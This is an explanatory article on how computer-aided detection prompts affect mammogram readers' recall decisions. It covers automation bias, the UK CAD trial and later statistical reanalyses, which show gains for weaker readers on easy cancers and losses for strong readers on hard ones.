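# How computer prompts change mammogram readers' decisions: reader skill, case difficulty and wrong advice

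## What is a computer prompt on a mammogram, and how can it be wrong?

A computer prompt is a mark that software places on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, over an area that may show cancer. Such software is called computer-aided detection, or CAD. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system in 1998, for use in breast screening. CAD only marks areas, and a person decides whether the woman needs further tests. The software's benefit or harm therefore depends on how that person responds to the marks, most of which are wrong.

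### How screening works

Screening looks for cancer in women who have no symptoms. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. Staff take two X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side, according to Cancer Research UK's *Overview of UK breast screening programmes*. A reader, who is a radiologist, breast clinician or specially trained radiographer, then examines the four images.

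*Human Factors in Computer-aided Mammography* (Hartswood, 1999), a thesis on an early British prompting system, describes the signs that mammogram readers look for. Microcalcifications are specks of calcium that resemble grains of salt. Masses are bright patches, which are more worrying when the edge is blurred or spiky. Less often, the only sign of a cancer is normal tissue pulled out of line or a difference between the two breasts. Harmless tissue can look like a tumour, and overlapping normal tissue can hide one completely.

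The reader decides whether to recall the woman, which means calling her back for further tests because cancer is suspected. Recall is not a diagnosis. In 2023–24 the English programme recalled 68,664 women and found 16,677 cancers, about one for every four recalls (NHS England, 2025). The following year it found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high*, 2026), so a reader sees more than a hundred normal cases for each cancer.

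English rules require two readers for every case. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel can decide. The government's guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), calls this arbitration. In the United States, a single reader using CAD has been more common.

Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds in women who were not recalled after their last mammogram. The government's separate guidance on them, *Breast screening* (2024), puts the rate in England at about 3 per 1,000 women screened. About 80% were not visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% showed changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7% were detectable by most readers. In 10,000 women, that makes about 30 interval cancers, of which about 24 were not visible, 4 were very subtle and 2 were detectable by most readers. So even a perfect aid could help readers find only about six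 of these cancers earlier per 10,000 women, plus any cancers found at the next round that were already visible on the earlier mammogram.

### Overlooking a sign and dismissing it

Readers can fail to recall a woman with a visible cancer either because they did not notice the sign or because they saw it and judged it harmless. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) note in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* that both happen.

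Prompts were designed only to keep readers from overlooking abnormalities. The June 1998 approval statement in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes a system that assists the radiologist in "minimizing observational oversights". A triangle over a cluster of specks directs the reader's eye to the cluster but gives no reason to think the specks are malignant. A reader who has already looked at them and judged them benign learns little from it. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) found no significant benefit from prompts in a UK trial with 50 readers, reported in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*. They suggested that one possible reason was that prompts "cannot serve as aids to decision-making".

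The early case for CAD overlooked this distinction. Warren Burhenne and colleagues estimated in 2000 that prompting could have prevented up to 77% of radiologists' misses. Such an estimate assumes that readers will recall every cancer the software marks, which Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, call optimistic. Readers were also meant to use prompts only for detection, but Hartswood observed them using prompts in whatever way suited the case.

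### The R2 ImageChecker, step by step

In 1998, the FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. Mammograms were still on film at the time. The system consisted of a computer with a built-in neural network and a reading station with a film conveyor, a light table and two monitors, according to SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*.

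1. A scanner turns the films into digital images.
2. The software searches these images for patterns typical of cancer and marks the areas that pass a preset threshold. In the version that Gilbert and colleagues used, an asterisk stands for a possible mass and a triangle for possible microcalcifications.
3. The reader examines the original films, without the prompts, and forms an opinion.
4. The reader calls up the prompts, which appear on a reduced copy of the mammogram, goes back to the films to check each marked area, and changes the decision if a mark has exposed something overlooked.

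According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the FDA requires radiologists to interpret the images before they see any CAD marks, and they must not disregard a finding because CAD left it unmarked. A reader who follows both rules can add a recall because of a prompt but can never drop one because a prompt is missing. Missing prompts are therefore harmless in principle, but readers might still come to rely on them for behavioural reasons that the rules don't address.

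The handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, cites a reported sensitivity of up to 90%, meaning that the software marked as many as nine cancers in ten. It also cites an average of 2.06 prompts per case from one study. Both figures are for an old product, and the sensitivity figure depends heavily on which cancers are counted. The review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* gives a sensitivity of 98–99% for cancers that appear as microcalcifications, but only 15–20% of detected cancers appear this way. For cancers with other signs, sensitivity was 75–89%, and sometimes as low as 50%.

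The measured sensitivity of CAD depends even more on when the cancers were found. Gilbert and colleagues ran a later version of the ImageChecker on mammograms from 1996 and compared its prompts with the locations of cancers found then or later. It marked 94% of the cancers that the original readers found in 1996, but only 17% of those found afterwards. Many of the later cancers were probably invisible in 1996, so 17% is not a fair measure of the software. But readers had found the other cancers without help, so the 94% is weak evidence of how often CAD would mark a cancer that a reader is about to miss.

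### What 1,000 women would produce

For 1,000 women of whom 8 have cancer, the two historical figures imply that the software places about 2,060 prompts and marks roughly 7 of the 8 cancers (90%). Each breast appears in two images, so a cancer can be prompted twice, and the 7 cancers account for between 7 and 14 prompts. The remaining 2,045 or more lie on tissue without cancer, so at best about one prompt in 150 points to a cancer. The average of 2.06 prompts per woman may count only false prompts, which would raise the total by a dozen or so.

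A reader who dismissed every prompt would therefore be right more than 99% of the time. In a study by Freer and Ulissey, cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the prompts.

For a reader's decision about a particular woman, what the software did with her case as a whole matters more than the number of prompts. There are five possibilities.

| Output | What the software did | Right or wrong | In 1,000 women |
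|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked cancer | Put a prompt on the cancer, and possibly others elsewhere | Right | about 7 |
| Incorrectly marked cancer | Put prompts only away from the cancer | Wrong | less than 1 |
| Unmarked cancer | Put no prompt anywhere | Wrong | less than 1 |
| Marked normal case | Put at least one prompt on a woman without cancer | Wrong | about 635 |
| Unmarked normal case | Put no prompt anywhere | Right | about 357 |

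The table's numbers for normal cases are based on another figure from Gilbert and colleagues, whose software marked 64% of normal cases. They used a newer version with its own threshold settings, so the table is an illustration and does not describe any one product. In another study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 82% of normal cases and 16 of 31 interval cancers.

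The software can miss a cancer by placing prompts in the wrong place or by marking nothing. Misplaced prompts at least lead the reader to look at the films again. An unmarked cancer comes with a blank prompt sheet, identical to the sheet for an unmarked normal case. There are at least 357 unmarked normal cases for every unmarked cancer, so a blank sheet is dangerous when there is a cancer because it nearly always belongs to a normal case.

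### Measuring readers

A reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls. A reader's specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader does not recall. Suppose a reader of the same 1,000 cases recalls 6 of the 8 women with cancer and 30 of the 992 without. Sensitivity is 6/8, or 75%, and specificity is 962/992, or 97%. The software's specificity is the share of normal cases it leaves without a prompt, which in the table is 357/992, or 36%.

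A reader's recall threshold is how suspicious a case must look before the reader recalls it. If the same reader became stricter, they might recall 5 cancers and 15 normal cases. Sensitivity would fall to 62.5% and specificity would rise to 98.5%, with no change in the reader's ability to tell cancers from normal cases. A fall in sensitivity alone therefore does not prove that prompts have made someone a worse reader, because the person may only have become more reluctant to recall.

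Discriminating ability is a reader's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, measured when reading without the computer's output (unaided reading). A perfect reader scores 1. Someone who recalls every woman has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and so scores 0. The imaginary reader above scores 0.72 before becoming stricter and 0.61 after, so the measure partly depends on the threshold.

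The case difficulty of a cancer is the share of unaided readers who fail to recall it. If 20 of 50 unaided readers fail to recall a cancer, its difficulty is 0.4.

Most experiments in this field use enriched test sets, which contain far more cancers, or far more software errors, than routine screening does. This makes rare events frequent enough to study. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a reader would have to read 7,500 cases to see 60 cancers. Taylor and colleagues put 60 in a set of 180. For a follow-up experiment, Alberdi and colleagues assembled 30 cancers of which the software had missed 20, where a tool with 90% sensitivity would miss 3. Overall percentages from such sets do not apply to routine screening, and readers may also behave differently when a third of the women have cancer.

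### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. According to Alberdi and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues introduced the term in 1998 in a study of pilots in a simulated flight, and divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act on a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when a mammogram reader does not recall a woman because her cancer has no prompt. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because of a false prompt.

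Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that tested the effects of missing prompts and wrong prompts separately. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, which included watching gauges and pressing a button when a needle entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced such events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to make an announcement 6 times and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate.

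They also had not assumed the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it caught 81% of events, when it caught 94%. Over all 100 events they did better than the unaided group, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so an aid can improve average performance and still do harm in the cases where it fails.

These results may not apply fully to mammogram readers, because the students were novices. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, reports that complacency, a closely related problem, also affects experts and that simple practice does not eliminate it. The harder problem is proving that the software caused a reader to miss a cancer. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see a needle in a red zone, so when an aided student misses it, the aid is probably the cause. But a cancer that the software fails to mark is often faint, and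 a reader might have missed it anyway. Only a comparison with unaided reading of the same cancers can show an error of omission.

It is also hard to tell whether prompts cause false recalls. Readers in the study by Gilbert and colleagues recalled 7% of marked normal cases and 2% of unmarked ones. The prompts could have caused this difference, but normal tissue that the software marks may well look like cancer to a reader too.

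### Present AI systems

Current AI decision support uses deep learning, in which a neural network learns from many thousands of images. *Efficacy of Mammographic Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection in Predicting Pathologic Complete Response* tested a late version of the ImageChecker alongside Lunit INSIGHT, a deep-learning product whose developer trained it on about 170,000 mammograms. The ImageChecker still showed triangles, asterisks and crosses, while Lunit's system outlines or colours a suspicious area and adds a score from 0 to 100%, where a higher score means cancer is more likely. Later versions of the ImageChecker also graded their advice, by drawing larger prompts where the evidence was stronger, but an explicit score bears directly on whether a visible sign is malignant, which the first prompts did not address. Current systems also generally place fewer false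 marks, so each mark deserves more attention than one of the old 2,060 did. Some screening services also use the score to sort cases before anyone has looked at them, for instance to decide whether one or two readers will see a woman's images. Under the US regulation that covers the ImageChecker, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, devices of its class are not for sorting cases or recommending a diagnosis. A low score from a current system is advice that the woman is probably healthy, but the absence of a prompt was never supposed to mean that.

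## Did readers simply ignore the prompts?

Taylor and colleagues found no significant benefit from prompts in a trial that ran from January 2001 to July 2002, funded by the UK's Health Technology Assessment programme. Later work on the same data makes it unlikely that this was because readers, faced with so many false prompts, stopped paying attention to them. The evidence on what the prompts did instead is less decisive.

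### The UK trial

The trial was meant to test whether less qualified staff, especially radiographers, could replace a radiologist as the second reader if they had prompts, according to *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). For that to work, prompts had to raise these readers' sensitivity without lowering their specificity.

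Fifty readers from five English screening centres took part: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians. Each read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, but none had experience of CAD. Of the 180 cases, 120 were normal and 60 were cancers. Screening had found 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists judged the original readers should have caught. The ImageChecker correctly marked 36 of the 40 screen-detected cancers but only 9 of the 20 interval cancers.

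Every reader read every case twice, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart. Taylor and colleagues randomised the order separately for each reader, so that remembering a case would not systematically favour either condition. Readers examined the films on a light box, circled or marked suspicious areas on a paper copy, and rated how suspicious each area was. They then chose one of four answers: recall, discuss but probably recall, discuss but probably not recall, or no recall. When readers had prompts, these appeared on the paper copy. In an earlier training session, readers learned how often prompts appear and which kinds of case tend to attract wrong prompts, and were told to look at the films first.

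Average sensitivity did not change significantly with prompts. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 76–80% both with and without prompts. The interval for specificity was 81–86% without prompts and 81–87% with them. The trial also found no evidence that prompts affected able and less able readers differently.

| Readers | Sensitivity unaided (95% interval) | Sensitivity aided (95% interval) |
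|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 75–81% | 76–81% |
| Radiographers | 71–81% | 69–79% |

These figures do not support using prompts to improve radiographers' performance. If anything, the radiographers' interval was slightly lower with prompts. But the two groups did not differ significantly even without prompts, so there was little evidence of a deficit for prompts to correct. With only 15 radiographers, the intervals are ten points wide, and the trial could easily have missed a modest difference in how the two groups responded.

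Taylor and colleagues then designed a second study to favour CAD, with 35 readers and 120 cases. They chose 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed, giving preference to those the software had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%. Neither rise was statistically significant, although both came close. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 6.4. An economic analysis of the two studies concluded that prompting would raise costs.

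Besides the point that prompts do not help with decisions, the researchers suggested that the software marked too many normal cases and too few subtle cancers. They also thought that readers might use prompts better after working with them for longer.

### What an unchanged average can hide

The average can stay the same either because prompts do nothing or because they help on some cancers and do harm on others. In an invented example, ten readers each read ten cancers, making 100 decisions. The software has correctly marked seven of the cancers and missed three.

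| | Recalls on marked cancers (of 70) | Recalls on missed cancers (of 30) | Total recalls (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Aided, readers ignore prompts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Aided, readers respond to prompts | 66 | 9 | 75 |

Sensitivity is 75% in every row, so the totals alone don't show how the last two differ. In the last row, readers gained six recalls where the software was right and lost six where it was wrong.

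The difference matters when the share of cancers that the software marks changes. If readers ignore prompts, their sensitivity will be the same with any software. If they respond as in the last row, software that marked 90 of 100 cancers would raise their sensitivity by nearly six points, and software that marked only 50 would lower it by nearly six. A trial result of "no effect" would then depend on the particular cases in the trial, and a screening service could not count on getting the same result.

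If this reasoning is right, prompts should help readers on a set of cases where the computer correctly marks more of the cancers. The second study used such a set, and sensitivity rose by three points, as expected, though the rise could have been due to chance.

### Decisions that changed

Taylor's team gave its raw data to a group at City University London that studies the reliability of systems that combine people and computers. The group's first reanalyses sorted the trial's decisions by whether the software had been right. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) first considered how much prompts could have helped. Unaided readers missed cancers in 741 of 2,994 decisions, a sensitivity of 75%, which is slightly below the range the trial reported. The software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those 741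 misses. If readers had recalled all of these women when they saw the prompts, and had made no other decisions worse, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 points.

The cases in which a reader recalled a woman with cancer in only one of the two readings show most clearly what happened instead.

| Cancers | Recalled only with prompts | Recalled only without prompts | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 147 | 113 | +34 |
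| Missed by the software | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| All | 220 | 202 | +18 |

With the prompts, readers recalled more of the cancers the software got right and fewer of those it got wrong. If the software's output had no effect, the changes in the two groups would differ this much by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.027).

The net gains are small compared with what was possible. Subtracting 34 from the 314 unaided misses leaves about 280 decisions in which readers did not recall a woman even though her cancer was prompted. So even if readers did respond to prompts, they often did not follow them.

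The changed decisions may not be an effect of the prompts, because readers also change their minds between two unaided readings of the same films. Someone who would recall a borderline cancer half the time will give different answers in half of all pairs of unaided readings. The trial included no second unaided reading, so it did not measure how often this happens. The 422 changed decisions in the table are about 14% of all decisions on cancers, and ordinary inconsistency could account for all of them. The City group's paper *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) also assumes that a reader's decision on a given case varies at random from one occasion to another.

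The direction of the changes is harder to explain by inconsistency. If prompts had no effect, about as many decisions should improve as get worse, both for the cancers that the software marked and for those it missed. If each changed decision were a coin toss, a split as uneven as 147 to 113 would come up about four times in a hundred, and a split like 89 to 73 about one time in four. The trial therefore gives some evidence that correct prompts helped, but only weak evidence, at the level of recall decisions, that missing prompts did harm. The City group later ran experiments with many more software misses to test for that harm directly.

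Even these odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because the changed decisions are not fully independent. They all come from the same 50 readers and 60 cancers, and the software missed only 15 of those cancers, so one or two unusual films could change the result. When Alberdi and colleagues counted each cancer once, by comparing how its difficulty changed between the two conditions, the contrast between marked and missed cancers was only just significant (p = 0.045).

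Normal cases provide firmer evidence that readers did not ignore the prompts. With prompts available, false recalls of unmarked normal cases fell by six percentage points, and the contrast between unmarked and marked cases was much clearer than for cancers (p = 0.003). A blank prompt sheet seems to have reassured readers, and in these cases the reassurance was correct. On marked normal cases, decisions got worse more often than they got better. These opposite effects would explain why average specificity barely changed.

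### Where readers put their marks

In all these figures, a recall of a woman with cancer counts as a correct decision. But a reader may recall her because of a harmless shadow and never notice the tumour. Further tests would then start from the wrong place and might miss the cancer. A prompt on the harmless shadow could cause such a recall, which would count in the trial as a success for CAD.

To separate the two kinds of recall in *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) went back to the paper forms on which readers had marked suspicious areas. For each cancer, a researcher traced the prompts and the tumour's true location, as identified by one expert radiologist, onto a transparent sheet. She then laid the sheet over each reader's form to see which marks coincided. The work took six months, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors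 in readers*. The documents for one cancer were missing, and all 50 readers had recalled another 14 cancers in both conditions, which left 45 on which prompts could have made a difference.

The analysis counts a recall as "true-target" if the reader judged at least one cancerous area to be suspicious, or more suspicious than anything else on the films. Otherwise it is a "false-target" recall.

| Decision | Unaided | Aided |
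|---|---|---|
| True-target recall | 1,242 | 1,254 |
| False-target recall | 196 | 196 |
| No recall | 704 | 692 |

About 13.5% of the recalls were for the wrong area. Each condition had 196 of these recalls, but in only 78 cases did the same reader recall the same woman for the wrong area in both. In the other 118, the reader had either found the cancer or not recalled the woman in the other reading. As in the invented example, equal totals hid many changes between readings, but here there is no sign that the prompts caused them. They may only show how inconsistent readers are on hard cases. The percentage also depends on the rule for deciding that a reader had found the cancer, and the researchers warn that another reasonable rule could raise or lower it.

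The analysis next compared individual areas. The 45 cancers had 82 cancerous areas in total. The software had correctly prompted 48 of these, left 33 without a prompt and given one a prompt for the wrong kind of abnormality. Readers could give an area a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the analysis treated 3 or more as suspicious.

| Cancerous areas | Change in share marked by readers | Change in share judged suspicious |
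|---|---|---|
| Correctly prompted | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Not correctly prompted | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| All | −1.0 point | −0.4 points |

The changes in the first two rows were statistically significant, and those in the last row were not. As expected if the effects cancelled out, readers who saw prompts found slightly more of the areas that the software had found and fewer of those it had missed. The gain is less certain than the loss. Even with a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach, the lower limit for the two-point rise in suspicion was only 0.01 points. The loss on areas without a correct prompt was larger and more certain. It need not have prevented many recalls, however, because a cancer often had more than one visible area and a reader had to find only one of them. True-target recalls rose by 12.

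Readers reacted most clearly to false prompts. On the films of women with cancer, they marked areas with a false prompt 12.3 percentage points more often when they could see the prompt, and judged them suspicious 4.9 points more often. For areas with a true prompt, both increases were 2.8 points. Some of the extra marks probably only recorded that the reader had looked, since the instructions asked for particular attention to prompted areas, but readers who ignored the prompts would not have made those marks. Alberdi and colleagues therefore reject the idea that readers ignored the prompts, and their case on this narrow point is strong. They had not yet entered the forms for normal cases, so the 4.9 points do not measure how many healthy women readers would recall because of false prompts.

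Videos of readers at work, recorded by the City group's collaborators, support the same conclusion. Readers tried to explain why the software had marked an area, and often dismissed the prompt once they had an explanation, such as overlapping shadows. One reader decided to recall a woman after saying of her case, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Readers could therefore have looked at the prompts even if they dismissed most of them.

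It is disputed whether such a reader was misusing CAD. When Eugenio Alberdi presented the 2008 results at a conference in Barcelona, he argued that a prompt is supposed to mean only that the reader should look at an area. AuntMinnieEurope reported that a radiologist in the audience who regularly used CAD thought it should also raise suspicion, saying, "That is exactly what CAD is for." The lesion-level figures cannot show how often prompts raised suspicion. The share of correctly prompted areas that readers marked rose almost as much as the share they judged suspicious, so most of the effect could have come from areas that readers had overlooked until prompted and then assessed for themselves.

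Not every study at the time found that missing prompts did harm. In *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, a 2005 conference abstract from another British evaluation, Gilbert, McGee and colleagues reported that the radiologist acted on some of the prompted cancers and was not adversely influenced when CAD left an abnormality unmarked. They suggested that looking at the films a second time might itself improve performance. The City group's 2005 and 2008 analyses are not independent of each other, because both use the same readings by the same 50 people. In the 2008 analysis, correct prompts mainly helped the less effective readers. Povyakalo and colleagues examined this pattern in 2013 by sorting the trial's decisions by reader and case.

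## Which readers and which cancers did prompts help or hinder?

With prompts, most readers in the UK trial recalled slightly more of the easy cancers, but the six best readers recalled fewer of the hard ones. Povyakalo and colleagues found this in 2013 when they analysed the trial's decisions by reader and by cancer. The loss per decision was about nine times the gain, but it was measured in only six readers and 15 cancers.

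An earlier analysis of the same data sorted the decisions by cancer alone. In 2005, Alberdi and colleagues reported that cancers missed by fewer than 60% of unaided readers tended to become easier with prompts, while the others tended to become harder. The 2013 analysis added a measure of each reader's skill.

### Scoring the cancers and the readers

Many of the trial's cancers were easy. Without prompts, all 50 readers recalled the same 18 of the 60 cancers, so those 18 had a case difficulty, d, of 0. The average difficulty was 0.24, and only 15 cancers had a difficulty of 0.5 or more.

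A reader's discriminating ability, s, is their unaided recall rate for women with cancer minus that for women without it. The average reader recalled about 75% of the cancers and 18% of the normal cases, for a score of 0.57. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The analysis uses the trial's 120 normal cases only to calculate this score, and the rest of it covers only the 60 cancers.

Six readers scored 0.65 or more. Without prompts, they recalled 79% of the cancers, compared with 75% for the other 44 readers, so more than half of their advantage came from recalling fewer healthy women. Across all 50 readers, Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant correlation between ability and sensitivity. A "strong" reader in this analysis therefore separates cancers from normal cases well but doesn't necessarily find many more cancers.

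### Estimating the effect of prompts

Because readers are inconsistent, the analysis gives each reader a probability, p, of recalling each cancer. One aided and one unaided decision are too few to measure that probability directly, so Povyakalo and colleagues estimated it from the decisions of readers with similar ability on cancers of similar difficulty.

They used logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to yes-or-no results. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so the formula predicts its logit instead, which can take any value:

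logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. The researchers converted d and s to d′ and s′ on the same kind of scale, with a small correction so that a difficulty of 0 would not become minus infinity.

They fitted one formula to the unaided decisions and another to the aided ones. Each could include a constant and up to nine terms: d′, s′, their squares and cubes, and the products d′s′, d′²s′ and d′s′². The products allow difficulty to matter more for some readers than for others. A formula with every term might fit accidents in the data, so the researchers selected terms with the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

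AIC = deviance + 2 × number of coefficients + a constant

Deviance measures how far the formula's estimates are from the actual decisions, and a lower AIC is better. The procedure starts with the constant alone. At each step it adds the most informative term and removes any that has become uninformative, and it stops when no change would lower the AIC. An extra term must therefore reduce the deviance by more than 2. The procedure produced these two formulas, in which each a and b is a coefficient estimated from the data:

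Unaided: logit(p) = a₀ + a₁d′ + a₃d′³ + a₅s′² + a₇d′s′

Aided: logit(p) = b₀ + b₁d′ + b₇d′s′ + b₉d′s′²

The estimated effect of prompts, which the researchers call their impact, is the difference between the two probabilities:

impact(d, s) = p_aided(d, s) − p_unaided(d, s)

An impact of 0.10 means ten more recalls in every 100 decisions by readers of a given ability on cancers of a given difficulty. The researchers called an impact significant when the 95% confidence intervals of the two probabilities did not overlap. They also tested how well each formula fit the decisions overall and found no sign that either fit badly.

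### Decisions aided and decisions hindered

Impact can also be calculated from the decisions that changed. Povyakalo and colleagues call a decision "aided by CAD" if the reader recalled the woman with prompts but not without them, and "hindered by CAD" if the reader recalled her only without them. Every recall made with prompts is either an aided decision or one of a pair in which the reader recalled the woman both times. Every recall made without prompts is either a hindered decision or one of such a pair. So:

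P(recall with prompts) = P(recall both times) + P(aided)

P(recall without prompts) = P(recall both times) + P(hindered)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

impact = P(aided) − P(hindered)

Alberdi and colleagues counted 220 decisions helped by prompts and 202 hindered by them over the whole trial, which gives an average impact of 0.6 percentage points.

The two labels don't show that prompts caused the changes, because an inconsistent reader who ignored every prompt would still produce decisions of both kinds. These chance changes cancel out on average, so only the difference between the two counts can estimate the effect of prompts.

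The researchers found the same pattern when they fitted formulas to the aided and hindered decisions. A fuller model, which they did not trim with the AIC, did not change it substantially, so the pattern does not depend on one choice of formula. But all three analyses use the same decisions, so their agreement is not evidence that other readers would respond in the same way.

### The largest estimated effects

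The two formulas give the impact of prompts for every combination of reader ability and case difficulty. The researchers repeated the fit for subsets of the cancers. The table shows the largest significant gains and losses they reported for three sets of cancers.

| Cancers in the fit | Ability (s) | Difficulty (d) | Recall unaided | Recall aided | Impact (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.510 | 0.28 | 66.3% | 75.0% | +8.7 |
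| All 60 | 0.758 | 0.50 | 73.5% | 51.0% | −22.5 |
| 45 correctly marked | 0.533 | 0.30 | 65.4% | 76.1% | +10.7 |
| 45 correctly marked | 0.758 | 0.46 | 70.5% | 27.7% | −42.8 |
| 15 the software missed | 0.672 | 0.62 | 46.7% | 30.6% | −16.0 |

In the first row, a reader of slightly below average ability looks at a cancer that 28% of unaided readers miss. With prompts, the estimated chance of recall rises from about two in three to three in four. In the second row, a very able reader looks at a cancer that half of unaided readers miss, and the estimated chance of recall falls with prompts from nearly three in four to about one in two.

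These are the extremes of each fit, so chance has probably exaggerated them. The large losses are especially uncertain because only one reader in the trial scored above 0.75. In the second row, the confidence interval for that reader's unaided recall is 60% to 84%.

The interval for aided recall in the same row is much narrower, 48% to 54%, but this precision is misleading. Every term in the aided formula except the constant contains d′, which is 0 when difficulty is 0.5. At that difficulty, the formula gives all 50 readers the same 51% chance of recall, whatever their ability. The estimated fall of 22.5 points therefore compares this fixed figure with an unaided one that does depend on ability.

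The aided formula has no term for reader ability alone because adding one did not improve the fit enough. This could mean that prompts removed the strong readers' advantage on cancers of medium difficulty, or that there were too few strong readers to affect a formula fitted to everyone.

The estimates for the weakest reader, who scored 0.367, are even harder to believe. For interval cancers, the fit implies that prompts raised this reader's chance of recalling an easy cancer from 66% to 93% and lowered the chance for a very hard one from 37% to 6%. For cancers found at screening, it implies that prompts lowered the chance from 91% to 61% for an easy cancer and raised it from 33% to 62% for a hard one. There is no obvious reason for prompts to have opposite effects on the two kinds of cancer, so the formulas are probably unreliable where a single reader supplies the data.

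### Counting the decisions

Povyakalo and colleagues also checked the pattern against the raw decisions. They divided readers at an ability of 0.65 and cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then compared actual sensitivity with and without prompts. They chose both cut-offs after looking at the fitted results.

| | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers | +1.6 points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8) | No significant effect |
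| 6 most discriminating readers | No significant effect | −14.5 points (95% interval −25.7 to −3.4) |

The two entries without numbers come from a simplified diagram in the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues, which describes the same general pattern.

Forty-four readers each judged 45 cancers, making 1,980 decisions, so a gain of 1.6 percentage points is about 32 extra correct recalls, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 55. Without prompts, these readers missed easier cancers 201 times, and the net gain equals about one-sixth of those misses.

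With prompts, the six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers fell from 40% to about 26%. Six readers and 15 cancers make only 90 decisions, so this loss of 14.5 points is about 13 recalls, with an interval from about 3 to 23. Without prompts, the six had made 36 correct recalls in 89 recorded decisions, so they lost more than a third of them. The other 44 readers reached 29% without prompts, so the best readers no longer had an advantage on these cancers when they used prompts.

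These two groups cover 2,070 of the trial's 3,000 pairs of decisions on cancers. The remaining 930 are the strong readers' decisions on easier cancers and the other readers' decisions on harder ones. The two groups had a net gain of about 19 recalls (32 minus 13), and the whole trial had a net gain of 18, so the remaining pairs added almost nothing to the net gain. Prompts may have had little effect on those decisions, or a small gain in one set may have offset a small loss in the other.

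Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that the trial found no average effect because positive and negative effects cancelled out. The counts only partly support this, since the 13 lost recalls offset less than half of the 32 gained. Even without those losses, sensitivity over all cancers would have risen by only about 1.1 points instead of 0.6, so the average barely changed mainly because the gain was small.

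The numbers do support their broader point that the balance depends on who reads and what they read. The estimates below assume that both effects hold elsewhere, prompts have no effect in the other two groups, and a quarter of cancers are hard, as in the trial. Strong readers made up 12% of the trial's readers. If they made up 25%, the gain and the loss would cancel almost exactly. If they made up half, prompts would lower average sensitivity by about 1.2 points. The confidence intervals are too wide to treat these figures as forecasts, but the same software could help one group of readers and harm another.

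### Readers and software miss the same cancers

Prompts can help most with cancers that readers would otherwise miss, but the software missed most of those too. Povyakalo and colleagues report that the software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers (82%) but only 4 of the 15 harder ones (27%).

The table uses their figures for the 44 less discriminating readers, reading without prompts, to estimate how often a reader and the software would miss the same cancer.

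| | Easier cancers (45) | Harder cancers (15) | All cancers (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader misses | 10.2% | 70.7% | 25.3% |
| Software misses | 17.8% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
| Both miss | 1.8% | 51.9% | 14.3% |

If a reader's misses were unrelated to the software's, both would miss 25.3% × 31.7% of all cancers, or about 8%. The actual overlap is about 14%, because misses by both are concentrated among the harder cancers. The bottom row is still calculated on the assumption that misses are unrelated within each of the two difficulty groups, but a direct count without that assumption gives the same answer. Across all 50 readers, Alberdi and colleagues found that 427 of 2,994 unaided decisions, or 14.3%, were misses of cancers that the software had also missed.

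Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, express the overlap as a formula:

P(both miss) = P(reader misses) × P(software misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same cancers tend to be hard for both, zero when their misses are unrelated, and negative when each is good at finding what the other misses. In the table it is 14.3% minus 8.0%, or 6.3 percentage points.

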